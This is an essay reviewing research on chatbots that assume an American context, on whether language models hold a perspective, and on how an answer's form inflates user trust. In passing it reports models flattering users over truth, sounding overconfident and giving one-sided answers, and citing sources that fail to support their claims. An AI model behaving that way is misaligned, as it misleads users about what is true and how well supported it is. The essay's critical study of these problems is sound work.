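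The prompts in both studies came from researchers. WildSEEK, the study by Ceron and colleagues in which about 9% of answers defaulted to the United States, used questions from ordinary users. Its scoring rules cover the savings example. An answer fails if it treats American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere when the question gives no sign of a country, and the rules list "$250,000 insured" as a warning sign. Answers are exempt if they say prominently that their information is American or prompt the user to check local rules, so "In the United States, the limit is $250,000" passes. Although that answer doesn't tell Maria what she wanted to know, it keeps her from thinking that it does.

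Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed on 3% to 5% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 10% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 14%. With search, Gemini's failure rate fell to about 9%, but Claude's roughly doubled, to 21%. Claude's rate may have risen because searches in English mostly return American pages, though Ceron and colleagues didn't test this.

I would not put much weight on differences of a few points, because people find this criterion hard to apply.

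Two of the researchers scored a sample by hand, and on American bias they agreed only a little more than chance (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Discussion raised the kappa to 0.40, still the lowest of the criteria they reported. The low agreement is understandable, since these judgments are easy to dispute. For example, they marked down an answer to "Tell me the easiest way to make the most money" that suggested DoorDash and Craigslist, but a reasonable person might have accepted it.

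In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a question omits the user's country but the user's earlier chats contain it. As a baseline, they gave four models only the questions, including location-sensitive ones such as a request for reliable mobile carriers. The replies suited the user's country only 8% to 11% of the time, which means little because nothing in the question revealed the country. It is more telling that the replies mostly applied to the United States or another Western country, when the models could have asked where the user lives or acknowledged that the answer depends on it.

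### When the source already names the place

The questions in all these tests omitted the country. In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2026), a media scholar in Norway, found an American default even where the source made the location clear. Rettberg uploaded documents to Google's NotebookLM, which can turn them into a podcast with two chatty artificial hosts. One upload was a set of Norwegian-language papers for a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen. In the podcast, a new master's programme was attracting applicants "from here in the US and internationally". The hosts described the faculty's income as a pie chart with a big slice of "tuition dollars" and a smaller one of government funding. Norwegian public universities charge European students no tuition and get most of their money from the state.

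The podcast also withheld the university's name "to protect privacy", although such papers are public in Norway. Rettberg suggests that the system may have translated the papers and removed the name before passing them to the part that writes the podcast. If so, that part worked from an English text about an unnamed university and filled in the kind of university that English texts usually describe.

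Another upload was a rude joke in which a fairy grants a man three wishes. It depends on the Norwegian word *mus*, which can mean "mouse" or "vagina", and the man ends up with an insatiable mouse. The hosts said "I see where this is going", then explained the joke as a story about wish fulfilment and a mouse that eats 34 meatballs. One of them remarked that a good joke is universal, which Rettberg interprets as an example of Haraway's "god trick". Human translators also lose puns, but a good translator would notice the loss and probably mention it.

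Rettberg used only four source texts and an empty PDF, with one product and one podcast format, and chose the texts because they were far from middle-class America. The study can't show how often such mistakes happen, or whether a Norwegian budget would fare better in an ordinary chat. It shows that supplying the context isn't always enough, because a system can lose it while producing the answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they named the country in the question. The more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers.

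### Asking, stating, listing and guessing

A chatbot that doesn't know where Maria banks could ask her, "Which country is your bank in?" She could answer in a second and get the right figure. The wording matters, because if it asked "Where are you?" she would name Leeds, where her hotel is. But frequent questions are tiresome, and Wang and Suresh note that they can be hardest on newcomers, who may not know the official terms they need for a reply. Garfinkel had his students ask their friends to explain ordinary remarks. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant, and she replied with some hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. People expect others to fill in the obvious, so a chatbot should not ask for a country before listing foods high in protein.

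Another option is to answer at once and name the assumed scope first: "In the United States, the limit is $250,000 per depositor at each bank." This adds four words, and anyone who banks in America needs no extra turn. Maria has to ask again, but she knows she has to. Wang and Suresh recommend putting the scope at the beginning, which makes sense because a reader who wants a number may stop reading once they find it. But this approach still treats one country as the normal case and leaves everyone else to do the extra work.

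A short list spreads that work more evenly. For the savings question, one sentence can give the American, British and EU limits, which would serve Ruth, Tom and Maria equally well but not a saver in La Paz. Somebody has to choose which countries to list, and *Location Not Found* suggests that a model without guidance will choose the United States and populous countries. Lists also grow quickly. Three deposit limits fit in a sentence, but three countries' rules on unemployment insurance would fill a page, most of it irrelevant to whoever asked, and every added figure can go out of date.

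Guessing the user's country saves them this trouble when the guess is right, but language is a poor basis for the guess. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 countries where French is an official language, and a Chinese student in Toronto who asks about her tenancy in Mandarin needs Ontario law. Account settings and internet addresses are better evidence, except for travellers, but using them requires the company to hold information that some people would rather keep private.

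Earlier conversations can help too, if the system finds the right one. In one of Okite and colleagues' examples, a user asks "which of our banks" has the best interest rates, and an old chat about a panel of speakers in Bengaluru suggests she means Indian banks. When the researchers gave the models the relevant chat, between 73% and 95% of replies to location questions suited the right country, compared with more than 99% when they stated the country outright. Finding the chat was much harder. A standard search through 200 past sessions ranked it in the top ten results in fewer than 1% of the hardest cases, which cover location, age and religion. The search looks for similar wording, and a chat about a panel shares few words with a question about interest rates. Okite and colleagues deliberately picked the least similar chats, so real histories should be easier to search, though still difficult.

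The worst thing about a wrong guess is that the user can't see it. In her Leeds hotel, Maria would get "£120,000" and have no reason to doubt it. Combining a guess with a stated scope fixes most of this: "Assuming your bank is in the UK, £120,000. If it's in another country, tell me which." Tom gets his answer straight away, and Maria can see the mistake and correct it in one line. For a question like this, the combination seems better than any of the methods alone. It depends on people reading the first few words, and none of these studies tested whether they do.

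How much a chatbot asks should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how long the user can wait. Someone about to move €150,000 can spare a moment to say where the bank is. But if a user asks for the emergency number and the chatbot isn't sure of the country, it should give 112 for Europe and 911 for North America before it asks anything, because the user may not have time to answer.

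## Whether a language model has a perspective

When a chatbot answers Maria's question with "$250,000", the answer depends on the assumption that she banks in the United States. Neither Maria nor anyone at the company made that assumption about her. It is also unclear whose values the care-home reply reflects when it gives weight to what a family can manage and none to a child's duty. Philosophers and AI researchers have variously proposed that such assumptions belong to everybody at once, to a particular set of people and texts, to whichever character the model is playing, or to nobody.

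### Everybody at once

The media scholar W. Russell Neuman gives the most hopeful answer. A person's income, nationality and family influence how they judge questions of justice. A language model has none of these, but it has learned from the writing of people with all kinds of incomes, nationalities and families. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) concludes that its moral judgements may come close to being impartial, and calls this a "view from everywhere".

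The comparison is with John Rawls's original position, in which imagined people choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides their class, race, sex, talents, religion and idea of a good life, but leaves them their general knowledge of economics and psychology. Rawls meant it for a society's main institutions, such as its laws on who pays for care, not for one family's decision. Someone choosing those laws might turn out to be a mother who can no longer wash herself, the daughter who washes her, or a son who lives abroad and sends money. Because they don't know which, they can't tilt the laws towards their own position. Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off.

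Rawls sought impartiality by asking people to reason as if they didn't know who they were. Critics reply that people can't really forget who they are. A rich man who tries still has a lifetime of being rich to reason from. Neuman suggests that a model doesn't need to forget anything, because it was never one person. A model might instead reach impartiality by combining many identities.

People who don't know who they are can still disagree about what to choose. Suppose one policy gives 90 people an income of 60 each and 10 people an income of 10, while another gives all 100 people an income of 50. The first has the higher average, 55 against 50. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred should choose the policy with the highest expected welfare, which is the first if welfare rises in proportion to income. Rawls's chooser would take the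 second, because under the first she might be one of the ten who get only 10. An impartial model could therefore choose either policy.

Neuman lists four things that could make a model sound impartial. It might reason as Rawls hoped, ignoring who people are and protecting the worst off. It might produce a statistical compromise between the positions in its training texts. It might repeat the outlook of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote many of those texts. Or fine-tuning might have rewarded talk of fairness, inclusion and avoiding harm. The care-home reply, which mentions safety, wishes and what a family can manage, fits all four, so a reader can't tell from the reply which one produced it.

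He therefore proposes testing a model on the same dilemma, first with no assigned identity, then after telling it that it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker, and then after telling it that it doesn't know which it will be. If the model reasons as Rawls hoped, its answer should stay much the same whoever it is supposed to be. Researchers would also replace familiar groups with invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated size, income and level of health. If the decision changes when only the name "Orins" is changed to "Christians", the model is responding to the label. In a harder version, the group that used to dominate is now the poorest, and researchers would check whether the model protects the people who are actually worst off.

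The last comparison is between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and its fine-tuned version. If concern for the worst off appears only after fine-tuning, it probably comes from the developer's choices rather than the breadth of human writing.

The view from everywhere is still a hypothesis. According to the abstract, the paper will present data from people, base models and fine-tuned models, but Draft 2.0, from October 2026, contains the proposals and no results.

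Even good results would not settle how much weight to give different people's writing. Neuman acknowledges that the training data does not represent everyone equally. Rich and well-connected people write and preserve more, and marginalised groups often appear only in outsiders' descriptions. Developers could add more of those groups' own writing, but someone would have to decide how much, and whether an authoritarian's opinions should count as heavily as anyone else's. Neuman says there is no neutral way to decide. That seems to be a large concession, because any fixed mixture is only one of many possible mixtures.

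He also counts it as an advantage that a chatbot has nothing to gain or lose, and expects the advantage to shrink as companies give models lasting goals. But Rawls's veil of ignorance works because the chooser could end up in the worst-off position and so has a reason to protect it. A chatbot will never grow old or need washing, so the veil can't explain why its answers might protect people who do.

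If the tests went well, a single impersonal voice would be less objectionable on moral questions. Neuman would still want models only to advise, and would want the people affected to be able to correct how a model represents them and dispute its weighting. A thumbs-down button is poorly suited to this. None of this would help with questions about savings, because an average of every country's deposit limit would be wrong almost everywhere.

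### A position built up in layers

Murray-Rust and colleagues answered Neuman a month later, arguing that the model speaks from somewhere and that the supposed everywhere is a somewhere "that has forgotten its address". Developers took only a sample of the world's writing, raters judged the model's replies, and a company and an operator wrote its instructions. Each of these steps favours some assumptions and values over others.

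For each layer, they distinguish who creates it, what those people intend, and what happens in practice. The table gives an example for each layer, adapted from their much larger table.

| Layer | Who shapes it | What they intend | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's texts | Authors, mostly unaware of the model | To inform or amuse their own readers | Chatbots report satire as fact |
| Collected texts | The makers of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages | Not a representative sample of the internet | Developers use it as a shared base for many models |
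| Fine-tuning | Raters and the staff who instruct them | Replies that follow the company's principles | The model flatters users at the expense of truth |
| System prompt | The operator's product team | A persona with set values | The model's usual position persists under the persona |
| Interface | Designers | To make clear that no human is talking | People respond as if somebody were |
| Conversation | The user | A reply in a chosen role | The user gets the model to break rules from earlier layers |

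A company can sincerely report what it intended, but its report may be a poor guide to what the model tells a particular user. Murray-Rust and colleagues find statements of intention at every layer, mostly claims of neutrality. Statements about creators tend to cover the people with the least power, such as raters, while outsiders do most of the research on how models behave.

They call what builds up in this way "positionality", and they prefer that word to "bias". Bias is a deviation from a standard. When a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, the law sets a standard, and an auditor can change only the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes. No law defines an unbiased reply about care homes, and the reply isn't a decision that an auditor could rerun. Anyone who calls it biased has to name the standard they are using, and researchers often don't. Ghosh and Wilson,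 whom Murray-Rust and colleagues cite, found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it.

Neuman agrees with his critics on this point. He argues that every charge of bias relies on some idea of what people are owed. A model that constantly invokes rights, tolerance and inclusion may have a defensible outlook, but calling that outlook unbiased makes one moral tradition the baseline for judging all the others.

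"Bias" still fits the savings question. There is a correct figure for Maria, and a model that keeps giving the American figure errs in a consistent direction that researchers can measure.

A weakness of the layered account is that origins alone don't give a reply a perspective. Particular people also make thermometers, which have no perspective. Showing that a reply has one requires evidence that other texts or other raters would have led to a different reply, or that the reply contains assumptions the user never supplied. *Digital Dirty Laundry* (Cotton, 2026) gives a small example of the latter. Given only a first name, ChatGPT completed a sentence about what that person likes to do. Manuel liked to cook spicy food, Mikael to build tiny robots, and Misaki to watch moonlight ripple on water. The example covers only a few names, but presumably nobody at OpenAI chose these associations deliberately.

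On the layered account, an interface should say where an answer comes from. A single line such as "made by an American company" would rarely be enough, because it describes one or two layers and leaves out the raters and the web pages.

Murray-Rust and colleagues also raise an ethical objection to their own proposal. Positionality comes out of feminist work on why marginalised people, including Black women, get less credit as knowers than they deserve. Applying it to machines built by corporations could look like taking the concept away from the people who developed it. They reply that they are using it to explain the opposite problem, why people give chatbots too much credit.

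Cotton shows more clearly where the comparison fails. In Barbara Neely's mystery novel *Blanche on the Lam*, Blanche is a domestic worker who learns her employers' secrets because they think she is stupid and don't bother to hide things from her. People also confide in chatbots because they expect no judgement and no consequences, and may tell one that they regret having a child. But a standpoint requires critical reflection on one's position, which a chatbot can't do, and what people tell it mainly benefits the company that controls the data.

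That seems right to me as far as standpoints go, and it suggests some caution about positionality too.

A researcher who states her position gives critics something to use against her, while a company that says its model has a "situated perspective" may sound thoughtful without taking that risk. The word "situated" works well when a critic uses it to describe what went into a reply, but less well when a company uses it to publicize its model.

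### One model, many characters

A chatbot asked to answer the care-home question as a strict grandfather who believes in filial duty will probably say that a good child keeps her mother at home. If it is asked to answer as an exhausted nurse, it will probably say something else. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, gives the classic account of this. A model continues a text in a way that fits the earlier text, which sets up a character. The user therefore meets one of countless characters the same model could have produced, and there is no special reason to treat any one character's views as the model's own.

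In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object hasn't settled on one. If the user returns to the same point in the conversation and asks for the answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

The distinction between a system and its character is older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA followed a script that turned people's remarks back into questions, playing a psychotherapist who seemed to care how a patient felt. Mallory (2023) points out in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that ELIZA was the system and DOCTOR was the character it played.

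Recent evidence supports much of this view. Bućan and colleagues (2026), whose audit Murray-Rust and colleagues cite, found that the framing of the prompt explained about 90% of the variance in models' answers to a political compass, a questionnaire that places people on political scales. A model with firm political opinions would answer more consistently across framings.

But few people who ask a chatbot about their savings or their mother assign it a role first. Fine-tuning and the system prompt have already given it a default character, the helpful assistant, and many users never use another. Neuman describes this assistant as calm and institutional, acknowledging all perspectives, avoiding offence and recommending compromise. Researchers have begun to study such default characters. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, work from 2025 found that models differ in character when values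 conflict, and a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues found that a model's own position persisted when it was told to adopt a persona.

The best reply to the role-play view is that a character's values can matter even if the model is only playing that character. An actor who has played the same detective every night for ten years still isn't the detective, but the audience has only met the detective. Similarly, if nearly everyone who asks about care homes gets the assistant's answer, then the assistant's values are the ones that matter to them, even if the model could have answered differently.

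The other characters also call for caution, because the grandfather is only a model playing a part. Neuman distinguishes three degrees of imitation. A model may copy a group's vocabulary, match its average survey answers, or reproduce how its members weigh one thing against another and disagree among themselves. Only the last would make a persona a serious guide to how real people judge. He suggests testing for it with people whose group ties conflict, such as a poor conservative or a wealthy woman, since a model that relies on stereotypes will reflect only one of the two. However good the imitation, a government can't consult a community by asking a model what its members would say, a practice he calls "technocratic ventriloquism".

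An interface designed with role-play in mind would show which character is answering and let the user change the character. It would also need to show that a character, such as a grandfather, is put together from texts.

### Words without a speaker

If a clerk at Maria's bank told her "$250,000", she could ask how he knew, complain to his manager and expect him to take it back if he was wrong. Several philosophers think that being answerable in this way is part of asserting something. A chatbot isn't answerable, so on this view it isn't a speaker. If a perspective has to belong to a speaker, the chatbot's reply doesn't express one.

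Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that people who assert something are answerable for it. On this view, asserting a claim is an act, so giving and evaluating reasons requires moral agency. If people can't hold a machine responsible for what it does, they can't hold it responsible for what it says either. Brandom describes conversation as a practice in which people keep score of what each of them is committed to. In *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people assess a model's outputs as part of this practice, but the model doesn't keep score itself.

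According to *AI assertion*, an asserter must produce text whose function is to describe things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model doesn't meet the first requirement, because it only continues text. Fine-tuning may give a chatbot's sentences the function of describing the world, but it is hard to see how anyone could sanction the chatbot. A user can click the thumbs-down button, which may affect a later version, but the chatbot loses nothing as a result.

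Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on two versions of this argument from 2026. Germán Massaguer Gómez calls the result an "epistemic responsibility gap", but adds that a model's outputs may still "function as assertions in a practically and normatively relevant sense". Yu Zhang calls the result "answerability-void argumentation", in which people treat a model's text as a reason in arguments although the model lacks the standing to be responsible for it.

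Users learn a lot from chatbots, which is hard to explain if nobody is telling them anything. Mallory explains it by treating chatbot conversations as make-believe. Suppose a chatbot's text is literally meaningless, because the program has no intention to communicate, doesn't choose to follow the conventions of a language and lacks the right causal ties to the things its words name. The text can still be a prop, just as a banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar even though nobody grew it for that purpose. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was only a program, but she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought people like her were deluded, while Mallory thinks she was imagining. People can also learn facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where a real town is by imagining Italy as a boot.

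*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses Ruyant's newer version of this view, which is limited to systems that don't learn from direct input from the world. The paper adds that the same words can be correct in the game, false about the world, and still effective. For example, a bank expert in a story might say "$250,000", but that answer is false for a saver in Madrid and could persuade him to leave €150,000 in one account.

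The argument goes wrong, I think, where it says that a perspective needs a speaker.

A world map with Europe in the middle has a perspective, because another mapmaker would have put something else there. We can see this without holding the map to account. Similarly, the sentence "it is not wrong in itself" gives less weight to a child's duty than many people would, whether or not anyone is accountable for it. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots are speakers at all. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue for taking seriously the view that chatbots can make assertions, though they find the objections weighty.

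The argument is much more convincing as a case that an interface should name somebody who will answer for the reply. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) allows that a chatbot's outputs may count as "proxy assertions" when people properly authorise or adopt them. If a Spanish bank put a chatbot on its website and stood by its answers, Maria could hold the bank to the figure. The paper also distinguishes responsibility for a claim from grounds for it. Maria needs both, because a bank could accept responsibility for a figure that nobody had checked, while a link to the deposit insurer would let her check the figure without making anyone responsible for it. A company can hardly guarantee that a chatbot's verdict on care homes is right, but it could take responsibility for letting the chatbot give one.

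### Facts, words and decisions

Suppose two researchers agree about everything anyone could discover about the care-home reply: which texts went into the model, who rated it, how the answer changes with the prompt, and who would bear the consequences if it did harm. One says the model has a perspective, and the other says it only produces text. They both expect the same from the next reply, so they disagree only about what the word "perspective" means.

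Much of the dispute over whether language models can assert things seems to be about word choice, because the following positions can all be true together. The philosopher Neri Marsili proposes that language models can assert in one sense and can't in another. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, says that models are sensitive to the norms of language without being responsible for keeping to them. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that chatbots aren't communicative agents by Jürgen Habermas's standards, but that they affect people who are. The choice of word still has consequences. Leighton warns that mistaking sensitivity for responsibility could let developers and operators avoid answering for harm.

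Other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. One could test whether a model's judgement about the Orins changes when their name is changed. Another could measure how much of the assistant's usual view of care homes remains when a user argues against it. A developer could also fine-tune the same base model twice, once with raters in Manila and once with raters in Munich, and compare the two models' replies to the same question. Matching replies would weaken the layered account for that question.

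If a perspective is the set of assumptions, values and context from which something is said, we can ask whether a language model has one without first deciding whether it is a speaker. Its usual replies to moral questions have a perspective, which a prompt can change a good deal. Good results on Neuman's tests might show that this perspective is fairer than most people's, but not that the model lacks one.

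Whether anyone is responsible for what a chatbot says depends partly on what lawmakers and companies decide. A legislature can make operators liable for some kinds of answer, and a bank can promise to honour what its chatbot tells customers. If neither does, a saver in Madrid who loses €50,000 because of a chatbot's mistake may have nobody to hold responsible.

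## How the form of an answer adds to its authority

The saver in Madrid loses money only if he believes "$250,000" in the first place. Critics of chatbots argue that the look and wording of the answer make him more likely to. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need to know something about the perspective behind a claim to judge how much weight it deserves.
2. A chatbot's answers rest on choices that other people would have made differently.
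3. The interface removes the signs of those choices and adds signs of authority.
4. Users therefore give the answers more weight than they warrant.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone who knows that chatbots leave out their assumptions could allow for the omission, as house buyers allow for an estate agent's flattering description of a flat. The premises give a reason to expect users to trust chatbots too much, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

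### Credibility excess

The philosopher Miranda Fricker called this kind of trust a credibility excess in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker has a credibility excess when hearers believe her more than her grounds for the claim warrant. A family doctor may have one when a patient asks about a rare disease that the doctor has barely read about. Fricker's main concern was the credibility deficit, in which prejudice leads hearers to believe a speaker less than they should.

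Fricker didn't think an excess of credibility normally wrongs anyone in the way a deficit does. The philosopher José Medina objected that credibility is often comparative. If Maria's bank clerk tells her €100,000 and a chatbot tells her $250,000, any undeserved credibility she gives the chatbot reduces the clerk's.

Murray-Rust and colleagues apply the idea to language models and suggest several causes: people think of machines as objective, a chat feels like talking to somebody, and the companies behind the models carry social weight. They also mention the "Whiteness" of the apparatus around AI.

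Excess trust is hard to measure without knowing how much trust an answer deserves. Chatbots get most ordinary facts right, so believing them most of the time is sensible. Experimenters can partly avoid the problem by changing only the form of a reply. If two replies make the same claim on the same evidence and people believe one more, they must be trusting at least one too much or too little.

### Claims that people can't check

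People consider who is making a claim. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) cites research by Gierth and Bromme, who found that the authors' interests influence how much people trust a scientific claim. This is reasonable, since a study showing that a vitamin pill prevents colds deserves a second look if the pill's maker paid for it.

But an unsigned claim can still deserve trust, as a train timetable does. The perspective behind a claim matters most when people can't check the claim themselves and don't have a record of the source's past success. A chatbot may have an excellent record on deposit insurance, but if most of the people who asked were American, that record is weak evidence that its answer to Maria is right. The care-home question is slightly different, because the user can weigh the reasons in the reply herself, though not any considerations it left out.

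The premise about other people's choices doesn't hold for every question, since any developer's model will give the same boiling point for water. Answers to social questions can vary much more. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested models on ambiguous situations, including some between teachers and students. When the narrator told the story in the first person, 13 of 36 replies went along with the narrator's account, compared with 7 of 36 for comparable stories in the third person. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model may judge a quarrel differently when a daughter writes "my sister refuses to help" than when a neighbour describes it.

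### What the interface removes and adds

Ghosh and colleagues object that a chatbot's single reply presents a selection as if it were objective. They add that older software made people's assumptions easier to see. Anyone can inspect the formulas in a spreadsheet, for example, but a chatbot shows only the result. Users who want to contest that result have to work out how to word the challenge, and doing so may not change much. This argument concerns design and does not establish how much users believe the replies.

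Other features make an answer seem to come from a competent person. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* how early ChatGPT answers appeared word by word, as if somebody were typing. Google's Bard paused before answering, which could look like thinking. Both called themselves "I" and wrote fluently. None of this is evidence that an answer is correct. In March 2023 one of the researchers asked ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late.

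Models also tend to sound sure. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared the advice that humans and models gave to quiz takers. The humans used hedging words about 40% more often, while the models used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely".

Adding hedges doesn't necessarily make an answer more open. In 63 of the 72 replies in *What Did They Mean?*, the model used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but built the reply around a single interpretation. A reply about care homes could likewise open with "it may depend on your family" and then assume throughout that the mother should move into one.

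Phrases such as "research shows" and "experts recommend" can add authority without giving the user anything to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched for such phrases in two large collections of real conversations, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Among some 369,000 replies that made a claim or recommendation and got a response from the user, 31.9% contained such a phrase and 1.33% contained a written web address. In a small check, about a third of the phrases their software flagged were false alarms. After allowing for that, replies with appeals to authority outnumbered replies with web addresses by about 16 to 1.

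The real gap is probably smaller, because many links that users saw on the screen must have been missing from the text of these records. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's replies in the data contain a web address, even though it is a search tool built around links.

Links can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search the web at length and write a report with citations. The audit split each answer into statements and used a language model to judge whether the listed sources supported them. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the tools. For Perplexity's research tool, the sources failed to support 97.5% of statements. Errors by the language model may partly explain such a high figure, since its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators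 (a correlation of 0.62).

The same audit used debate questions worded to favour one side. It counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against, and a one-sided answer as overconfident if it scored five out of five for confidence. The research tools were less overconfident than the ordinary search engines, but GPT-5's still gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions and Copilot's to 94.8%.

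A one-sided answer isn't always bad, because sometimes the evidence is one-sided too. An answer could also pass as balanced by adding a single objection to ten paragraphs of advocacy. An answer that is both one-sided and completely confident is more worrying on a question like the care-home one, where a user could easily mistake a disputed judgement for a settled one.

### One reply or a list of results

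Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as whether the American government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. One group used an ordinary list of search results, another a chatbot, and a third a chatbot that gave references. All three systems drew on a balanced set of 47 documents for each topic, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

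People who used a chatbot asked more questions that leaned towards what they already thought. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this worse. The documents were the same, so the difference must have come from how people accessed them. But the difference was in what people looked for, so it doesn't show that they believed a given claim more because a chatbot had made it.

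In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing belief. In September 2023 they gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Some participants also saw replies with links, presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers picked the questions so that half of the replies were wrong.

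People without the AI reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, while those who saw its plain, unhedged replies did so for only 19%. When the AI was right, its users answered correctly 88.5% of the time, against 77.9% for people without it. When it was wrong, its users were correct 33.0% of the time, against 64.7% for people without it. So one convenient reply replaced most of the searching, which lowered accuracy when the reply was wrong. The form of the replies can't explain the whole drop, because their content was also wrong.

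### Whether citations raise trust regardless of quality

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while the rest saw citations taken at random from other participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five did.

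According to the paper's summary, this was true even of random citations, but its detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When they checked a random citation by holding the mouse over it to see the address, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So people did notice bad citations when they checked, but they checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and a bad citation is most likely to impress people who don't check it.

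*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations help people catch mistakes. The researchers gave 308 Americans obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify the right answer and, separately, the wrong one. It produced plausible paragraphs for both. The table shows what happened when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

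| What came with the wrong answer | People who agreed with it | Confidence in their own final answer (1–7) | People likely to ask a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 4.92 | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 5.47 | 27.6% |
| Links | 68.2% | 5.43 | 47.1% |
| Both | 76.9% | 5.61 | 25.6% |

The explanations fit the critics' argument well, because they made people more likely to accept a wrong answer and much less likely to question it. Sometimes an explanation contained evidence against the answer. The answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People were less likely to accept wrong answers with contradictions like this, but they still accepted 70% of them.

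Links had a more mixed effect. They cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but people who saw them still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers and were surer of their final answers than people who saw no links. More than half of the participants (189 of 308) never clicked on one. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate pages. The *DeepTRACE* audit suggests users can't count on links like these.

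The agreement figures overstate how much people relied on the chatbot, because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong without help. The differences between the rows are better evidence than the totals.

### Whether a chatbot should say "I"

The medical experiment also compared two ways of admitting doubt. In one group, half of the replies began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The information was otherwise identical.

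The first-person wording reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. With the impersonal wording, agreement fell to 77.6% and correct answers rose to 67.9%, but these changes were too small to rule out chance. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the results don't support the common reading that "I'm not sure" works better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the plain replies and only 70.9% of the hedged ones, a bigger drop than in the first-person group.

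*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a longer list of phrases. How much doubt a phrase expressed affected people's reliance on the answer far more than whether it used "I" or "it". People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 8% of the time when it began "It is not clear, maybe it's". That gap might be a single person, because the percentages in the list are all multiples of four, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase. Reliance rose to 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

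The effect of a hedge also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but that Japanese speakers are more likely to ignore the hedges. Their risk of relying too much on a model was 1.5 times that of English speakers.

The two wordings seem to give people different ideas about where the doubt comes from. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the medical AI's uncertainty to the limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or the evidence was in conflict. In the savings example, "It's unclear how much of your savings is protected" wrongly suggests that the law is vague, when the law is clear and the chatbot doesn't know where Maria banks.

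Some designers and philosophers would like chatbots to sound less like people. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) is about ways to reduce human-like behaviour in systems that generate text, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz has argued that chatbots shouldn't use emojis. The main reason, given by Heersmink and colleagues, is that people tend to trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. The word "I" also wrongly suggests that a person has thought about the question and will stand by the answer.

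In an answer about care homes, "It is not wrong in itself" sounds like a fact, while "I don't think it's wrong in itself" sounds like a judgement that somebody else might not share. Removing the "I" removes the last sign that anyone could disagree. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, guidance for designers, recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…", but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

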